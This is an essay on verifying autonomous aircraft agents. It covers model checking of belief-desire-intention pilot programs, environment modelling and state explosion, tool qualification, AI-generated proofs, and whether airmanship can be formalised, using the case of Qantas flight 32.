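The environment model supplies the alerts. In 2011 it had three parts, for the sensor, the navigation system and the air traffic controller, but did not represent the aircraft or the sky. The sensor part could report at any moment that an object was approaching or had gone. The navigation part could request a new heading, and the controller could grant or refuse clearance. By 2014 there were seven parts, including fuel, weather and the health of the aircraft. The agent polls each part in turn, which prevents a flood of messages and reduces the number of situations to check.

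*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a procedure that deliberately leaves out the physical world. The examiner first works out from the program which messages can reach the agent. The model checker then tries every combination of them, including sequences that real traffic would never produce, so nobody has to predict how real traffic behaves. This is practical because the agent's decisions rarely depend on exact measurements. The agent responds to an alert that is either on or off, while the autopilot handles the infinitely many possible headings and speeds.

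The checker, Agent JPF, runs the program and tests the formula at each state, which is a complete snapshot of the agent and its environment. Where the environment could send either of two messages, the checker follows one, then returns to the saved snapshot and follows the other. If it reaches a snapshot it has already explored, it backtracks, since nothing new can follow. If the formula fails anywhere, the checker stops and prints the steps that led there as a counterexample. If it explores every branch without finding a failure, the property holds on every run of this program in this environment model.

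### Fast checks on a sketch, slow checks on the program

The 2011 study checked two versions of the agent. The first was a simple model written in PROMELA, the modelling language of the SPIN checker. It represented the agent as a single process with a variable for the phase of flight, and SPIN checked each rule in milliseconds. The second was a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, and Agent JPF took minutes or hours to check each rule.

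Most of the difference comes from what each tool runs. A step in the SPIN model changes a few variables. Agent JPF runs the agent language's interpreter, which is written in Java, on a modified version of the software that normally runs Java programs. In one of the 2014 checks, it executed about 564 million Java instructions to cover 28 states.

The slow check, which uses Agent JPF, has the advantage that it can examine the same program that flies the aircraft. Webster and colleagues point out that if an aircraft's real software is in another language, such as SPARK Ada, a model of it in PROMELA or Gwendolen may be inaccurate, and checking an inaccurate model doesn't provide useful evidence. They connected their own Gwendolen agent to a flight simulator, where it made the aircraft's decisions.

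The researchers planted a realistic error to test whether the check would catch it. The faulty plan no longer gave collision avoidance priority over navigation and started both responses at once. Near an aerodrome, the aircraft would begin turning right to avoid an object and then turn left to navigate. The checker found the fault when testing the head-on rule.

One planted error can't show what share of real errors the method would find, but it does help address the concern about vacuous passes. The head-on formula can fail only on a run in which the agent believes an object is approaching, so that condition must arise in the model. An examiner could also plant a hundred small errors and count how many make a formula fail. Some of the undetected errors would be harmless, but others would reveal a requirement that nobody had written down, which is hard to discover in any other way.

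### The fuel reading that stayed in memory

The 2014 study also reports an error that nobody had planted. Each time the fuel system answers the agent, the agent adds a belief with the fuel level and the number of the message. It should delete that belief later. If it doesn't, it will hold two fuel levels after the next reading, only one of them correct, and might approve a route for which it has too little fuel. The property is:

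□(B fuel(level, L, N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Whenever the agent believes that message N gave fuel level L, it will eventually stop believing it.

The check failed after 28 states and 5 minutes 41 seconds. Webster and colleagues ran it again in a mode that prints the agent's beliefs at every step. When the check failed, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh and was parked at the ramp, but the agent's beliefs still included a fuel reading of 200 litres. They first suspected the plans for approach and landing, but those deleted the reading properly. They then went through the rest of the program and found that the agent received a fuel reading at three points in a mission but deleted it at only two. The missing deletion belonged in the planning for the initial taxi out. They added it to one plan, and the corrected agent passed after 365 states and 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds.

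The check that passed took about 21 times as long as the one that failed, because the search must cover every possible run unless it finds a bad one. During the passing check, the search went back to an earlier state 625 times and continued from there.

Simulated flights had missed the fault because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel, so an out-of-date reading never led to a bad decision. The fault was found because someone thought to check whether old fuel readings are deleted. The checker's statistics suggest that this did not require an exhaustive search, since the check failed on the first run, before the search had gone back to try an alternative. The old reading was probably also in the agent's memory at the end of the simulated flights, where anybody who looked for it could have seen it. The exhaustive search was more useful after the repair, when it showed that no other combination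 of messages in the model leaves a reading behind.

The formula is too weak to rule out the danger. "Eventually" allows the agent to hold two readings while it chooses a route and delete the old one afterwards. A formula that addressed the danger directly would forbid the agent from requesting a route while it holds readings from two different messages.

### What a pass guarantees

Fisher, Dennis and Webster express the general guarantee in a formula whose core is:

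B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Here φ is anything the agent might try to achieve, and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. For example, an agent that believes it will run out of fuel on the way to Sumburgh never commits to going there.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for guaranteeing the agent's choices rather than their outcomes. The first is that nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. The second is that people already judge one another by their choices, and regard a person as acting safely if the person considers the available information and competently makes the safest decision they can see. Judging choices also separates an agent that gets into danger unknowingly from one that chooses it knowingly, which Fisher, Dennis and Webster think may matter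 a great deal to the public. It also examines whether the agent means well, which the safety case for an ordinary aircraft usually assumes of the pilot.

If the sensor misses another aircraft, the agent's false belief can lead to a fatal collision even though the agent has broken none of these formulas. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this. They use model checking to show that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and other methods have to show how accurate those beliefs are.

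A satellite example shows how the methods fit together. Nobody can prove that the satellite will always stay on its path, because gas from a broken fuel line may push it off. But the checker can prove that if the agent believes the satellite is off its path, it will form the intention to return. Engineers can separately prove that the path-planning software gets the satellite back once the agent starts it, and test whether the sensors detect the drift. If the thrusters may break beyond repair, the checker can prove only that eventually the agent either believes from then on that the satellite is on its path or has reported a problem to the ground. Failed proofs also exposed several bugs. In one, the satellite tried to go to two places at once when a new instruction arrived during a repair.

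The comparison with how people judge one another also has a weakness. An examiner doesn't excuse an applicant who lands on an occupied runway sincerely believing it was clear. Looking out and cross-checking the instruments are part of flying, and the American test requires applicants to recognise an approaching stall as well as recover from one. An agent judged as a pilot would have to be assessed on how it forms its beliefs as well as on how it acts on them.

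The formula also holds vacuously for an agent that never forms beliefs about the consequences of its actions. The examiner therefore needs other formulas that require those beliefs. For example, whenever the agent believes it has too little fuel for the route, it must also believe that the route is unsafe.

Checking either kind of formula requires an agent with explicit reasons. The checker evaluates "the agent believes it has taxi clearance" by looking for that entry in the agent's store, and the programmer's plans determine which decisions depend on it. A neural network contains no such entry, only a very large set of numbers. Fisher, Dennis and Webster note that a system run by a neural network can act autonomously, but its reasons for acting are often opaque. A language model can write out a reason when asked, but checking that text would not necessarily check what produced the decision.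 An examiner can still test whether a learned system turns when it receives an alert, but cannot distinguish a mistake from a knowingly bad choice, and the guarantee depends on that distinction.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends that designers use explicit rules for high-level decisions and confine learned components to tasks that are hard to describe in rules, such as recognising objects in images. It also recommends that the rest of the system stop a failure in a learned component from spreading.

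### Putting distances into the model

Webster and colleagues added a small model of the physical world to their check of the rule against flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, to narrow the gap between what the agent believes and what is true. In this model, the agent's aircraft is flying straight and level when an intruder approaches head-on at the same height and never changes course. The sensor detects the intruder 20,000 feet away. The agent selects the avoidance phase, and the aircraft turns right, then resumes its course when the intruder is out of range.

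The checked formula requires that the agent never believe separation is unsafe. The model adds that belief according to the true distance, so this formula, unlike most formulas about beliefs, also covers whether separation is actually unsafe, at least within the model.

With the sensor range fixed, there is only one run to check, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this looks much like a test. They argue that it does more than a test because the checker examines the property at every step and can print the steps that lead to any failure. They then had the checker try all 1,001 sensor ranges from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet), in one-metre steps. The aircraft stayed more than 500 feet apart in every case. Their closest approach was 944 feet with the shortest range and 1,129 feet with the longest.

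In a detailed flight simulator, the same encounter with a sensor range of 20,000 feet gave a minimum separation of 820 feet, 309 feet less than in the checker's model. One reason was that the model's aircraft switched instantly to a heading 10.6 degrees to the right, while the simulator's turned at 0.83 degrees per second and took almost 13 seconds. Adding that turn rate to the model reduced the separation to 929 feet, still 109 feet too much, perhaps because the model also left out the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn. Webster and colleagues repeated the check with the improved model, and the rule still held at every range.

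Both versions erred on the unsafe side by predicting more separation than the simulator did. Here the separation was still above 500 feet after allowing for the error, but with a worse sensor it would not have been. In the first model, the separation is about 5.6% of the sensor range at both ends of the scale, so a sensor with a range of 10,000 feet would give about 565 feet and pass. But the error might not shrink with the sensor range, because an aircraft takes just as long to turn when it sees the intruder late. If the simulator's figure were again about 309 feet lower, the real separation would be around 256 feet. This rough extrapolation suggests that an examiner who relied on the first model could approve an aircraft that breaks the rule by a wide margin. It would be safer to make the model deliberately pessimistic, with slower turns than the real aircraft makes.

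Luckcuck calls the difference between such models and the world the "reality gap", and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest challenge outside the autonomous system. Crude models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which researchers could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a low-fidelity simulation. That result is encouraging for finding bugs in the program, but it doesn't help with a quantity such as separation, where the crudeness of the model causes the error.

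A more detailed environment model can also reduce what a check covers, since some of the agent's plans never run if the modelled flight paths never trigger the sensor. Webster and colleagues suggest checking the same agent in several environment models, from the most abstract to the most detailed. For the 500-foot study, they also cut the agent down to the plans it needed to avoid the intruder, so the check can't show what the full agent would do if the intruder appeared just as a fuel warning or a controller's instruction arrived.

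### When the runs multiply

The obvious extension is to vary the intruder's speed and heading as well as the sensor range. Testing 100 speeds and 100 headings would turn the 1,001 runs into about ten million, even with only one intruder. The abstract models grow just as fast. If three alerts can each be on or off, and the agent checks for alerts ten times, there are more than a billion (2³⁰) possible sequences of messages. This growth is called state explosion, and Webster and colleagues describe it as the main limit on model checking.

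Different sequences often lead to the same state, so the checker can stop following a sequence when it reaches a state it has already explored. This happened 261 times in the successful fuel check. Designers can also reduce the work by making the agent ask for information in a fixed order, as the Executive does, or by checking components one at a time and using logic to combine the results, as in the satellite example.

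Another remedy is to check a simplified version of the program. Webster and colleagues cite 1994 work in which Clarke, Grumberg and Long checked a program with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states this way. But someone then has to show that the simplified version behaves like the real one, a problem that checking the program itself avoids. In 2011, Webster and colleagues expected a more complete agent to take longer to check but could not say how much longer.

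### A copilot that questions its sensors

A later project handled the sensor problem inside the agent. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot for an air taxi with a human pilot in command. In one scenario, tall buildings make satellite positioning (GPS) unreliable. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser sensor and an inertial unit, and warns the pilot when the GPS position differs. The pilot can accept or reject the warning. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the copilot proposes alternatives. Because the agent now decides which sensor to trust, a model checker can examine that decision.

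Bhattacharyya and colleagues used one tool to prove that the pilot and copilot together would have certain properties if each met a list of requirements. For example, the system should not stop using a sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. They then had to show that the copilot met its requirements. The copilot was written in Soar, a rule-based language modelled on human reasoning, so they wrote a translator from Soar to the language of a model checker called nuXmv. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the blocked landing.

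The work, which also included simulation, turned up nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translator, and one each in the requirements for the copilot and for the pilot. The copilot recommended switching to another sensor without checking that the new one was reliable. Its rules also covered throttle settings below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, so the throttle could exceed its maximum. A tester who tried a few dozen settings could easily miss this gap.

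Bhattacharyya and colleagues restricted the inputs to values that matched the simulated aircraft's behaviour. Without this restriction, the checker reported failures in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or a sensor failed and recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. The first case was presumably unrealistic, but the second is harder to dismiss because GPS reception does come and go among tall buildings. An examiner would want to see a list of the assumptions used, because every assumption that removes a false alarm also removes a set of situations from the check.

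The requirements and the copilot didn't match perfectly either. The requirements mention a sensor that the copilot recommends, but the Soar program didn't represent one, so the team checked the nearest equivalent. The team attributes the mismatch partly to designing the copilot and the requirements in parallel, and recommends building the agent from the requirements in future.

### Why the checker needs approval too

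An error in the translator can make the examination itself give the wrong result. Soar doesn't record whether a variable is a whole number or a decimal, so the translator had to work it out, and it got some of them wrong, which let properties pass that should have failed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed because the proofs succeeded immediately. For a regulator, a false pass is the worst kind of error because it may put a faulty agent in the air, whereas a false alarm just delays the applicant.

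DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft, and its supplement DO-333 covers the use of formal methods, including model checking, as evidence. A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, in which an applicant shows that a tool is trustworthy enough for its results to be accepted as evidence. In 2014, Webster and colleagues wrote that Agent JPF would need rigorous qualification before a regulator could accept its evidence.

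NASA's *DO 333 case studies* apply model checking and two other formal methods to a flight guidance system to illustrate how they could meet certification objectives. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* include a simulated qualification of Java PathFinder, the checker that Agent JPF extends, and NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* include one for another checker, Kind 2. These studies are useful groundwork, but they don't qualify Agent JPF, which adds an interpreter for agent programs and a way of testing formulas about beliefs. A mistake in either addition could produce a false pass even if Java PathFinder worked perfectly.

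The applicant can avoid qualifying the whole checker by having it produce a detailed proof of its result, which a much smaller program then checks. The applicant has to qualify only the smaller program, because any error in the checker would lead to a proof that the smaller program rejects.

### What has happened to the cost of proof

The same division of labour allows AI to write proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He expected this to change the economics of formal verification, which had been too expensive for most software.

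By October 2026, this had largely happened for one kind of property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs had taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). They cover the compiled code, the form in which a processor runs a program, so they also rule out errors introduced when the programmer's text was compiled.

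EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 points at which test programs call the libraries. The proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Such an input can have more than 500 million bits, so no search could try every combination, but a proof can cover them all at once.

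This changes what an examiner can reasonably ask of a pilot agent. A proof doesn't have to enumerate states, so it can avoid the state explosion. An applicant could try to prove that the complete agent obeys the 500-foot rule for every sensor range and turn rate between stated limits, instead of checking a cut-down agent at 1,001 ranges and one turn rate. Proofs about moving aircraft involve geometry and continuous motion, so success with software libraries doesn't guarantee success here. But in earlier work that Webster and colleagues mention, Platzer and Clarke used a proof assistant to show that a roundabout manoeuvre for two aircraft is always free of collisions.

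Even when proofs take less work, someone still has to find the requirements and model the environment. "The program never crashes" is a good requirement for almost any software, and it can be written without interviewing pilots. The requirement to delete old fuel readings came from somebody thinking about how this particular agent could go wrong. The proofs about the libraries also depend on a model of a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented. An aircraft's environment model needs measured turn rates, sensor ranges and the behaviour of other pilots. If its turn rate is wrong, a proof will be off by as many feet as a search.

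## Whether airmanship can be examined

Proofs cover only written requirements, and much of what people expect of a pilot isn't in the Rules of the Air. People in aviation call this airmanship, the judgment and conduct of a competent pilot beyond the written rules.

### What aviation means by airmanship

The entry *airmanship* in the glossary of ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, gives two official definitions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines airmanship as the "consistent use of good judgement and well-developed knowledge, skills and attitudes" to achieve the aims of a flight. The FAA's 2004 definition combines an understanding of the principles of flight, precise handling on the ground and in the air, and sound judgment that makes the flight as safe and efficient as possible.

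The UK Civil Aviation Authority's page *Airmanship* uses Tony Kern's account from his 1996 book *Redefining Airmanship*. Kern also begins with consistent good judgment and well-developed skill, which he bases on strict flight discipline and thinks pilots acquire through systematic practice. He adds situational awareness, a grasp of what is going on in and around the aircraft, which pilots get from knowing themselves, their aircraft, their environment, their team and the risks. Self-knowledge has a fairly plain counterpart in software. A pilot should know when tiredness or inexperience makes a flight unwise, and an agent could hold beliefs about which conditions its developers tested it in and whether any of its plans fits the current conditions.

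Pilots disagree about how high the standard of airmanship is. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after both engines lost power, called airmanship "the absolute mastery of the aircraft and the situation at all times". The columnist who quotes him in AOPA's *Proficient Pilot* doubts that many pilots have ever had such mastery, and thinks there may be no perfect definition of airmanship.

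None of these definitions tells an examiner what to look for, so regulators and airlines have broken competence into parts that an instructor can grade. CAAT's *Guidance Material for Competency Based Training and Assessment* (2025), from the Thai regulator, is a recent guide to this approach. AviationHunt's *Human factors in aviation* lists ICAO's eight core competencies for pilots:

- applying procedures
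- communication
- managing the flight path with automation
- managing the flight path by hand
- leadership and teamwork
- problem-solving and decision-making
- situation awareness
- workload management

The instructor has a list of observable behaviours for each competency. The grade, commonly from one to five, depends on how many of these behaviours the pilot shows, how often, and how the situation turns out. So instructors already assess much of airmanship, although nobody has reduced it to rules.

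### Fifteen properties from interviews with experts

In 2014 Webster and colleagues tried to express airmanship in logic. They asked experts what pilots should do that the Rules of the Air don't cover, and used the answers to write fifteen formulas for their agent, the Executive. They call airmanship "somewhat nebulous" and present the fifteen formulas as a sample. The Executive initially failed the formula about deleting old fuel readings, but after a repair it passed all fifteen.

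Seven of the formulas are about paying attention: to controllers, other aircraft, weather and closures, fuel, position, the planned route, and the condition of the aircraft. The one for fuel is:

□◇B polled(fuel)

The box and diamond together mean "again and again". At every moment, the agent believes it has polled the fuel system or will believe so later. The agent periodically deletes this belief, so it has to keep polling to satisfy the formula.

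The formula captures part of paying attention, since an agent that stopped asking about fuel halfway through the flight would fail. But it sets no interval, so an agent that asked once an hour would pass. It also doesn't require the agent to do anything with the answer, so a pilot who checked the gauge every minute but didn't notice that it showed more fuel than at take-off would satisfy it.

The formula for watching traffic also doesn't cover the approach to land. It applies only in cruise and during an avoidance manoeuvre, because the Executive doesn't poll its traffic sensor in other phases. The New Zealand CAA's *skill courtesy and sound decisions* explains airmanship to pilots as a way of avoiding close calls at unattended aerodromes, where arriving aircraft converge and no controller separates them.

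Three formulas require the agent to know its fuel level before it taxis, cruises or begins an approach. With A for "the agent does" and the names shortened, the second is:

□(A enactRoute(cruise) ⇒ B fuel(M))

Whenever the agent orders the planner to start the cruise, it has some belief about the fuel level. M can be any amount, including zero, so an agent that knew its tanks were nearly empty could set off across the sea and pass. The planner gives each route a figure for the fuel it needs, so a better formula is within reach:

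□(A enactRoute(cruise) ⇒ B(fuel ≥ needed + reserve))

Two formulas cover diversion after a notice that airspace on the route has closed, for example because of a smoke cloud. The weaker one requires only that the agent eventually believe it has started a diversion. The stronger one requires the agent to ask the planner for a new route, then receive one, then order it flown. Neither requires the agent to compare routes, although each route comes with a safety figure. On the American practical test, the examiner wants to know why the applicant chose the diversion airport, but the agent could answer only that the planner had suggested the route.

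The two formulas about the mission are stranger. One requires the agent to keep the goal of completing its mission until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this is strict, because the agent must keep the goal even after deciding that it is impossible, and that it might be better to let the agent give up. Many pilots would call this the opposite of airmanship, since pressing on to the destination in worsening weather is a well-known cause of crashes. The other formula requires the agent to stop trying once the mission is complete, which Webster and colleagues describe as almost too obvious to state for a human commander. The formula about deleting old fuel readings is similarly obvious, since a pilot who has just read the gauge no longer believes the previous reading.

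Ten of the fifteen formulas, those on polling and fuel levels, belong under situation awareness in ICAO's list, but they cover only its first step, getting the information. None of the fifteen concerns teamwork. They require the agent to listen to controllers but not to tell them anything.

Temporal logic can express more than this. An agent that knows how much fuel it had at take-off and how fast the engines burn it can predict what the gauge should show. If d is the largest difference worth ignoring, a requirement to notice a strange reading within time T could be:

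□(B(|reading − predicted| > d) ⇒ ◇[0,T] B suspect(fuel))

An agent that satisfied this formula and kept its prediction up to date would notice a stuck gauge or a bad leak. The 2014 checks did not test for this, because they assumed that sensors are always accurate. But the formula covers only one of the many comparisons a pilot might make, and someone has to think of each one in advance.

### The argument from tacit skill

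Most of the fifteen properties read like instructions for a beginner. That may just be because Webster and colleagues wanted to demonstrate a method, but some philosophers would have predicted this result.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued that acting skilfully can't always mean consulting a rule and then obeying it, because choosing a rule that suits the occasion also takes skill. If that skill required consulting a second rule, choosing the second would require a third, and so on without end, and the person would never act.

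The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, and he called the knowledge they cannot put into words tacit. *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979) cites his observation that attending to the details of a skilled action "destroys one's sense of the context" and disrupts the performance.

Stuart Dreyfus worked in operations research at Berkeley and his brother Hubert taught philosophy there. They studied pilots for the US Air Force, which wanted better training for emergencies. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, drew on interviews with pilots, flying manuals, and accounts of learning chess, jazz and languages. They describe five stages:

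| Stage | How the person works | Example from flying |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognise without experience | Moves the controls in response to an instrument reading or the angle of the horizon |
| Competence | Recognises meaningful patterns, learned from examples, and follows guidelines about them | Sees that the aircraft is too high on the approach or close to a stall, and knows how to correct it |
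| Proficiency | Sees the whole situation in the light of a goal, so that some patterns matter more than others | When landing, ignores the ground beyond the runway until it may be necessary to abandon the approach |
| Expertise | Responds to the situation without working out what to do | Has the experience of flying rather than of operating an aeroplane |
| Mastery | Stops monitoring the performance and becomes absorbed in it | Flies, for short periods, even better than usual |

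On this account, experts no longer use the beginner's rules, even unconsciously. The 1979 report's strongest evidence is an Air Force study of how pilots look at their instruments. Instructors spotted wrong readings faster and more accurately than students. The students seemed to scan the panel in a systematic pattern, but the researchers could not detect one among the instructors. The Executive resembles the students in that it polls its subsystems in a fixed order.

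This evidence is suggestive but thin. The instructors may have followed a pattern too complicated for the researchers to detect, and interviews reveal more about how flying feels than about how the brain does it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that they can't rule out stored rules in principle, and rely instead on the lack of evidence for them.

In 1979, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that instructors recognise emergencies by their resemblance to others they remember, so the facts they point out to trainees only approximate what they respond to themselves. If they are right, interviewing experts is a poor way to collect requirements, because experts asked for rules will give the ones that beginners use.

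Applied to the examination of an agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Airmanship in an experienced pilot is largely an ability to recognise situations and respond well to them.
2. Nobody, including the pilot, can state this ability completely as rules.
3. A model checker tests only what somebody has stated as a formula.
4. So an agent could pass every check that anyone is able to write and still lack airmanship.

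Some people draw the stronger conclusion that an agent made of written rules can't have airmanship at all. That conclusion also assumes that only the human ability could produce the same conduct.

Even the weaker conclusion doesn't hold for every skill, because stating how to do something is different from stating what counts as success. Few cyclists can explain how they balance, but anyone can specify that the bicycle must reach the end of the road without falling over. Similarly, an examiner can specify a landing's touchdown point, speed and distance from the centreline without knowing how the pilot judges the flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown. The argument is much stronger for decisions such as whether to continue towards a destination as the cloud lowers. People disagree about what counts as success in these decisions, and the outcome can't settle the disagreement,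 because a reckless pilot may arrive safely. To recognise a bad decision, an examiner needs some of the experience that a pilot needs to make a good one.

### Judging a skill without stating it

Nobody can write down the standard for airmanship, so instructors already grade pilots on performance, and they could grade an agent the same way. Experienced pilots could watch recordings of simulated flights and score them against the usual list of behaviours, without knowing whether a person or a program was in command. They would rely on their own tacit skill to judge. The result would be a sample of expert opinion about a limited number of flights, without the completeness that makes model checking attractive. The lack of a written standard therefore limits what model checking can show about airmanship more than what an examination can show.

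Another reply is that software may become competent by a route that no human takes. In 1979, Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that the best chess programs still played only at expert level, though they considered three million sequences of moves to a grandmaster's 200 or so. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by calculating even more. Computers now also recognise faces, read handwriting and understand children's stories, all of which the 1979 report gave as failures of formal computer models. But they do so with neural networks, which learn from examples, so the brothers' doubts about hand-written rules have held up better for recognition than for chess. The brothers had also allowed for something like neural networks, since they thought a device that compared whole patterns, as an optical hologram does, might recognise situations without a list of features.

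In a cockpit, software has some advantages over the instructors in the Air Force study. A person's attention is limited, so they must choose which instruments to look at, whereas a program can compare every reading with a prediction many times a second. It would probably be better than any pilot at spotting a single wrong reading. On a badly damaged aircraft, however, it might find hundreds of discrepancies at once and have to work out which ones share a cause.

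Human pilots also fail at airmanship. In 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 briefly lost their airspeed readings, put a flyable airliner into a stall and held it there until it hit the Atlantic. It is fair to compare an agent with licensed pilots, who rarely have Sullenberger's mastery. On the five-stage model, a newly licensed private pilot has probably reached competence and perhaps proficiency. By the same standard, an agent for a light aircraft doesn't need an expert's intuition. An agent for an airliner needs more skill, which the pilots in the following case had.

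### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc burst in one of its two left-wing engines. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes what the crew did in the hour and three-quarters before they landed. Debris had damaged the wing, the fuel system, the hydraulics and the electrics. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed one fault after another, each with a procedure to follow. Five pilots were in the cockpit, the usual three and two check captains.

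Some of the faults were in the yellow hydraulic system, which puzzled the crew because the engines on the right wing power that system and all the damage seemed to be on the left. They suspected the monitoring system was faulty, so they called up the engine and hydraulic displays and discussed what they saw. They decided that the monitoring system was probably working and that they should follow its procedures. Airbus later confirmed that every message had matched a real condition.

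The polling formulas leave out this kind of noticing. The reading that seemed wrong was right, so an agent that discarded every implausible reading would have ignored a real fault. One that believed every reading would have reached the correct answer sooner, but only by luck. The crew reasonably doubted the reading and sensibly checked other evidence before acting. A programmer could write a plan for resolving a doubt this way, but it is harder to list everything that might raise one.

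Some of the crew's information came from outside the instruments. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing, and on the way a passenger who also flew for Qantas pointed out the tail camera's picture on the entertainment system, which showed fuel leaking from the wing. An agent could poll all seven of the Executive's subsystems without fail and still miss the leak. When the fuel messages came up, the crew decided not to move any more fuel between tanks, partly because of such damage.

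Then the crew had to work out whether they could stop on the runway. When they entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight into the landing calculator, it displayed "no result", because at or below that weight it added a safety margin for each failed system. Above that weight it added only one margin, so when they entered the actual weight, 41 tonnes over the maximum, it found that the aircraft could land with 100 metres to spare. An agent that treated "no result" as "cannot land here" might have looked for another airport while fuel leaked from the wing. Airbus later calculated that, with full braking, the landing needed about 2,300 metres of the 4,000-metre runway.

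The emergency continued after the aircraft stopped. Fuel was leaking near brakes at 900°C, and one engine wouldn't shut down. The crew could have sent everyone down the escape slides, but people often get hurt that way. The ATSB cites an American study in which 8% of those involved in such evacuations were injured. The crew waited while firefighters laid foam, then let the passengers leave by stairs on the right-hand side, with cabin crew ready to deploy the slides if a fire started. The investigators concluded that this was probably the safest option. The crew had to weigh likely injuries against a small chance of disaster that nobody could quantify for them.

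Some of the ATSB's findings count against the argument from tacit skill, though the events described above seem to favour it. The ATSB found that the crew had acted "as a competent team in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". They worked through the displayed procedures in order, which took about 50 minutes. The investigators thought that the captain and first officer would probably have responded similarly without the extra pilots, though perhaps more slowly. The effect of the fuel imbalance on the aircraft's handling was rated as minor in later simulator tests.

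The case also fits awkwardly with the idea that experts act without working things out. These experts discussed their doubts aloud, checked displays and did calculations. Dreyfus and Dreyfus allow for this in their 1979 report, which says that a pilot who remembers no similar situation examines the instruments and reasons from theory. So intuition may explain more about the last 800 feet, which the captain flew by hand after the autopilot had disconnected for the second time, than about the hour before. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to program such reasoning, because an argument is easier to write down than a feel for the controls. But the crew also had to decide what was worth arguing about, and they had no checklist for that.

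No one can say exactly how much the crew reasoned and how much they sensed. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, so during the long wait on the ground it recorded over the discussions that followed the explosion. The ATSB reconstructed those discussions from the aircraft's data and the crew's recollections.

The case also tests the fifteen properties. An agent could have satisfied all the polling formulas throughout the flight without working out what had happened to the aircraft. The mission formula would have required it to keep the goal of reaching Sydney, which the crew sensibly gave up.

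### Rules that an examiner can read and skills that nobody wrote

If rules capture so little of airmanship, an obvious alternative is to let software learn it, and learned systems can now fly very well. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, reported in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 fighter in flight tests while a person supervised. An AI agent had already flown an earlier test aircraft, the X-62A, in a dogfight. In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026) reported in August that AI agents on the X-62A had carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat at longer distances. In 2023, Swift, a learned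 system from the University of Zurich, beat three human champions at drone racing.

These results are strong evidence that software can acquire a skill that people can't put into words. No engineer wrote down how Swift should take each corner. The results are weaker evidence about airmanship as a whole. A dogfight or a race has a clear winner, so a system can practise in simulation millions of times and learn from the score. Nobody has a score for deciding when to doubt a hydraulic warning or when to keep passengers off the slides. Developers could instead train a system on experienced pilots' verdicts without stating the standard behind them, but the system would be only as good as those verdicts and the situations they cover.

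An examiner can inspect the rules of an agent that has them written down, but such an agent may lack the skill needed in an unfamiliar emergency. A learned agent may have that skill, but it stores no reasons that a model checker could look up, so the examiner can only measure how often it does well.

Luckcuck's advice to keep high-level decisions in explicit rules and leave recognition to learned components suggests a way to reduce the problem. A learned component would raise a suspicion, such as "these hydraulic readings don't fit the damage". The rule-based agent would then have to seek other evidence and settle the question in time:

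□(B suspect(s) ⇒ ◇[0,T](B confirmed(s) ∨ B dismissed(s)))

One formula could require the agent to confirm or dismiss any suspicion about a system s within time T. A second could forbid it to do anything irreversible based on a reading it suspects, unless waiting would be more dangerous. A model checker could test both formulas for every suspicion the learned component can express. Together, the formulas would cover much of what the Qantas crew did about the yellow system.

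The division has two weaknesses. The agent can handle only suspicions that its designers gave it terms for, and "something is odd about this aircraft" may not be one of them. Also, if the learned component detects nothing odd, no suspicion arises and the first formula passes vacuously. The examiner therefore has to measure detection separately, by giving the component many strange situations that its developers didn't choose.

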